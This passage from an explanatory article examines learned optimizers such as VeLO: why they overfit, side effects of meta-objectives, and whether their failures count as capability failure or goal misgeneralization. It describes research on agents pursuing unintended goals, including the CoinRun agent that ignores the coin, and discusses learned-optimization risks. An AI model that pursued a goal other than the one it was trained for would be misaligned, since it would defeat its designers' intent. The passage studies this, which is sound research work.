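Clipping didn't change the network being trained, the data or VeLO's own weights, so the overfitting must have depended on the gradients VeLO received. The paper doesn't explain why clipping helped. Clipping shrinks only the largest gradients, so unusual batches count for less in VeLO's running averages, and the network being trained may fit those batches less closely. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor would have little effect on VeLO's per-weight network, because VeLO divides that network's inputs by their typical size. The paper doesn't mention clipping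 for Adam, which might have benefited too.

Other remedies change the learned optimizer. Thérien and colleagues list adding regularization, meta-training for held-out loss, and using the learned part only to choose the settings of a conventional optimizer. The large hierarchical optimizer from 2020 was meta-trained for held-out loss. VeLO's developers ranked that optimizer by training loss and noted that this was slightly outside its intended use. Ranking by held-out loss would have put VeLO slightly outside its own intended use, because VeLO was meta-trained for training loss. Metz and colleagues list giving users control over both kinds of loss as an open problem.

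### Side effects of the score

VeLO's meta-objective scores only the end of the run, so it doesn't penalize the plateaus and occasional rises in VeLO's mid-run loss.

A rise in the loss can be harmless or the start of a divergence, and the only sure way to tell is to let the run finish. In Wu and colleagues' noisy quadratic, for example, the rise was harmless: a schedule optimized for the final loss let the loss grow mid-run.

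The first part of a VeLO run is a poor trial because the loss drops late in the run. A complete run with a declared length of 2,000 steps gives a better quick impression of VeLO than the first 2,000 steps of a 20,000-step run. The short run includes the late drop, although it can't reveal problems that appear only after many more steps.

Scoring the average loss has the opposite side effect. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues meta-trained small recurrent optimizers for average loss and compared them with conventional optimizers, each using the best of 2,500 settings tried. The learned optimizer had a lower average loss than SGD with momentum on random linear regression problems, but momentum was still reducing the loss late in the run, after the learned optimizer had lost its advantage.

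Early progress affects the average loss more because early losses are much larger. In a 100-step run, reducing the loss from 10 to 5 for the first 10 steps lowers the average by 0.5. Reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 for the last 50 steps lowers the average by only 0.0045, even though it makes the final loss ten times smaller.

### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

Researchers distinguish two ways a trained agent can fail in a new environment: it can stop doing anything sensible, which is a capability failure, or it can keep its skills but use them for something other than what its training rewarded, which is goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They had earlier called it "objective robustness failure" and took the new term from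 work by Shah and colleagues.

Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points. During training, it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. An agent that died or got stuck would have shown a capability failure instead.

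The game generated its training levels at random but always put the coin at the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a world model and a reward model. A better world model would reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is wrong, the agent could also become more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

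A mid-run plateau in VeLO's loss is a case of misspecification, not goal misgeneralization. VeLO's designers scored only the final loss, so VeLO can plateau and still score well. Even before meta-training began, the score differed from what the user wanted. In CoinRun, by contrast, the designers rewarded what they wanted, but the agent learned something else that had earned the same reward in training.

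Applying the terms "capability failure" and "goal misgeneralization" to update rules is an extrapolation, since Langosco and colleagues studied game-playing agents, and Metz and colleagues attribute VeLO's failures to how unfamiliar the tasks were. Most of those failures resemble capability failures, because when the loss diverges or falls too slowly, VeLO isn't competently achieving some other result.

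VeLO's trouble with trained networks is closer to the CoinRun case. Although the meta-training tasks varied enormously, every run started from random weights, much as the coin was always at the end of the level. When VeLO takes over a network that Adam has trained, the run is new but the weights are not random, and updates suited to random weights may do damage. Unlike the CoinRun agent, though, VeLO shows no sign of skill at anything else when the loss spikes and then partly recovers.

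Applying the CoinRun remedy here would mean starting some meta-training runs from trained weights. Others would probably still need to start from random weights, because the version of VeLO that Kristiansen and colleagues always started from trained weights could hardly train from random ones. ELO's meta-training already mixes fresh and resumed runs, but the resumed networks come from that same meta-training, so it doesn't directly test whether a learned optimizer can take over from Adam.

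*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes changing the training objective to minimize the worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable result and the agent's result. The paper shows that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes the average result over environments, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst expected regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, although they didn't always find policies that approximately minimized the worst expected regret.

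For a learned optimizer, the corresponding regret would be the difference between its final loss on a task and the best final loss any optimizer could reach. Metz and colleagues tried a related method for VeLO, normalizing each task's loss by the performance of baseline optimizers. They couldn't run the baselines on an unlimited supply of generated tasks, so they trained a network to predict the baselines' learning curves. This was more complicated than rescaling the meta-gradients and worked no better, though they still believe it is closer to the right solution in the long run. It would still have averaged over tasks instead of concentrating on the worst ones.

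### Does an update rule have a goal?

A system can show goal misgeneralization only if it behaves as if it had a goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the base objective, which training uses to select a system, from an objective that the trained system may pursue. They call a trained system an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents.

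VeLO is an optimizer in a different sense, because at each step it computes one update for each weight instead of generating several candidates and comparing them. The loss comes from the user's task, and the gradients carry most of the information about how to lower it. If the user replaces an image classifier with a language model, VeLO applies the same frozen rule to a different loss. It therefore has a clear base objective, but its design has no obvious place for a second one.

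Langosco and colleagues offer a test that doesn't require looking inside the system. It compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the system did:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first explanation treats the system as an agent with a goal $R$, and the second treats it as a device following a fixed rule $d$. The $\eta$ terms are the weights given to each goal or rule before seeing the trajectory. Goal misgeneralization requires that the reward in the new environment is low and that the agent explanation is, on average, more probable than the device explanation.

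The one-weight optimizer that diverged at curvature 10 moved from 1 to −9, 81 and −729. The rule "subtract the gradient" predicts these positions exactly. The goal "get as far from the minimum as possible" predicts them much less well, because it doesn't explain why the sign changes at every step or why the distance grows by a constant factor of nine. So unless the prior strongly favours agents, this optimizer is a device with an unsuitable step size.

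The test is less decisive for VeLO. Describing VeLO as a device requires describing its LSTM and its bank of small networks, so the answer would depend heavily on how much weight one gives to complicated rules compared with simple goals. Langosco and colleagues computed the two probabilities explicitly only for a grid world.

### What is inside a learned optimizer

Maheswaranathan and colleagues analyzed simpler optimizers to find the rules they follow. Each was a recurrent network whose only input was the gradient, and each was meta-trained on a different task. The tasks were solving linear regression, minimizing the Rosenbrock function, training a network with 8,577 weights to separate two crescents of points, and training a digit classifier with 82,250 weights.

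The researchers held an optimizer's internal state fixed and plotted its update against the gradient. The slope of this curve is the effective learning rate. For plain SGD the curve is a straight line that never changes, while the learned optimizers' curves moved and bent in several familiar ways:

- A run of gradients in one direction shifted the whole curve, as momentum does.
- The curve flattened for large gradients, a soft form of gradient clipping.
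- Several large gradients in a row made the curve less steep, which lowered the effective learning rate, much as in RMSProp.
- In the linear regression and digit optimizers, the learning rate rose and then fell even when every gradient was zero. The internal state was drifting toward a resting point, which produced a schedule without a step count.

Early in meta-training, one optimizer for linear regression relied almost entirely on momentum. Its learning rate and momentum constant matched the best tuned values, and the researchers reproduced nearly all of its behaviour with momentum alone. Meta-training had in effect tuned two constants, which could be wrong for other problems, as a hand-picked learning rate can be. Explaining such a failure does not require attributing a goal to the optimizer.

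These results may not extend to VeLO, which has many more inputs and a much larger network. Metz and colleagues recorded the outputs of VeLO's LSTM on about 100 small tasks and found that the outputs clustered by type of task and stage of training. This shows that VeLO behaves differently in different situations, but not that it has a goal.

The strongest hint that VeLO has a goal of lowering whatever loss it receives is the experiment in which it received the held-out loss in place of the training loss and the overfitting slowed. But the gradients still came from the training data, so VeLO received no information about which direction would lower the held-out loss. A simpler explanation is that VeLO took smaller steps because it had learned during meta-training to do so when its loss input rises, since a rising training loss often means that the steps are too long. In this experiment the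 loss input rose because of overfitting, and smaller steps happened to slow the overfitting.

For the failures in the table, "goal misgeneralization" adds little to "capability failure". The term would be more useful if someone found a learned optimizer that, on many unfamiliar tasks, reliably produced a particular result other than a lower loss.

### Is it only distribution shift?

A sceptic could say that these failures need no special vocabulary. A learned optimizer is a function fitted to example training runs, and it does worse on runs unlike them. An image classifier does worse on unfamiliar photographs for the same reason.

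Much of the evidence supports this view. Results have improved with more varied tasks, longer meta-training runs, and meta-training on the task of interest. Metz and colleagues continued meta-training VeLO on one small transformer with 2,000-step runs. VeLO's speed-up over Adam on that task rose from 3.2 to 4.2, and its performance generally improved by about 10% on a version of the transformer four times as wide.

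But the comparison with a classifier leaves out the feedback described earlier. In Vítků and colleagues' long runs, the 2016 LSTM became unstable even on its own meta-training task. Before those runs started, they differed from meta-training only in length.

The rule also can't correct itself during use, because its weights are frozen. The extra meta-training on the small transformer did change them, but it took 16 accelerators about five days for that one task.

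Neither property is unique to learned optimizers. A classifier is usually frozen too, and a CoinRun agent's moves determine what it encounters next. Adam has both properties, since its formula is fixed and its updates change the gradients it later responds to, but its steps stay close to a chosen size. The sceptic is therefore right about the general cause. However, feedback can make a small initial difference grow over thousands of steps, so the size of that difference doesn't reliably predict how badly the run will end.

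### History and mechanism

A historical explanation attributes a failure to what meta-training contained, and it is good for locating where failure starts. VeLO's results on the crystal network worsened near the longest run lengths in its meta-training, and Kristiansen and colleagues' short-run version collapsed at run lengths absent from its meta-training. This kind of explanation is much less useful for predicting whether a run will diverge, stall or recover.

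That depends on the mechanism, meaning how the rule turns its inputs into updates. The one-weight optimizer can illustrate this. Take two versions of it, both meta-trained at curvature 1. One subtracts the gradient, and the other does the same but never moves by more than 1. At curvature 1, both reach the minimum exactly, in one step and two steps respectively from a starting weight of 1.5. At curvature 10 they behave very differently:

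| Step | Weight, no cap | Weight, steps capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −13.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 121.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1,093.5 | 0.5 |

Both versions have the same history, and both become unstable around the minimum once the curvature exceeds 2. But the first diverges, while the second bounces back and forth forever at a ninth of its starting loss. Someone who looked only at the loss might call the first run an explosion and the second a plateau.

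The optimizers that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied differed in a similar way. The linear regression optimizer stayed mostly on the straight part of its curve. The Rosenbrock optimizer used the flat part more, perhaps because this let it take large steps along the valley floor without diverging if it strayed onto the steep sides. The digit optimizer's curve bent back, so a very large gradient produced a smaller update than a moderate one. This happened with several random seeds, and the researchers don't know whether it serves a purpose.

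Here the meta-training history explains the mechanism, since each optimizer's clipping suited the gradients of the task it was meta-trained on. Maheswaranathan and colleagues hope that linking mechanisms to meta-training tasks will let people know in advance when an optimizer is safe to use on a new problem. They also warn against reading too much into some patterns. For example, the digit optimizer used lower learning rates for biases (the constants added to each unit's total) than for weights, but it may have been responding to another difference between them, such as gradient size.

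Metz and colleagues list reverse-engineering VeLO as an open question, so the best evidence about its mechanisms comes from changing one thing while it is in use. For example, the developers' tests of extended runs suggest that out-of-range time inputs are part of the mechanism. VeLO's meta-training explains only why those inputs were unfamiliar.

It is reasonably clear that training the language model with 8 billion weights was unstable because VeLO had been meta-trained on much smaller tasks. The loss curve alone can't show which of the suspected mechanisms caused the instability.
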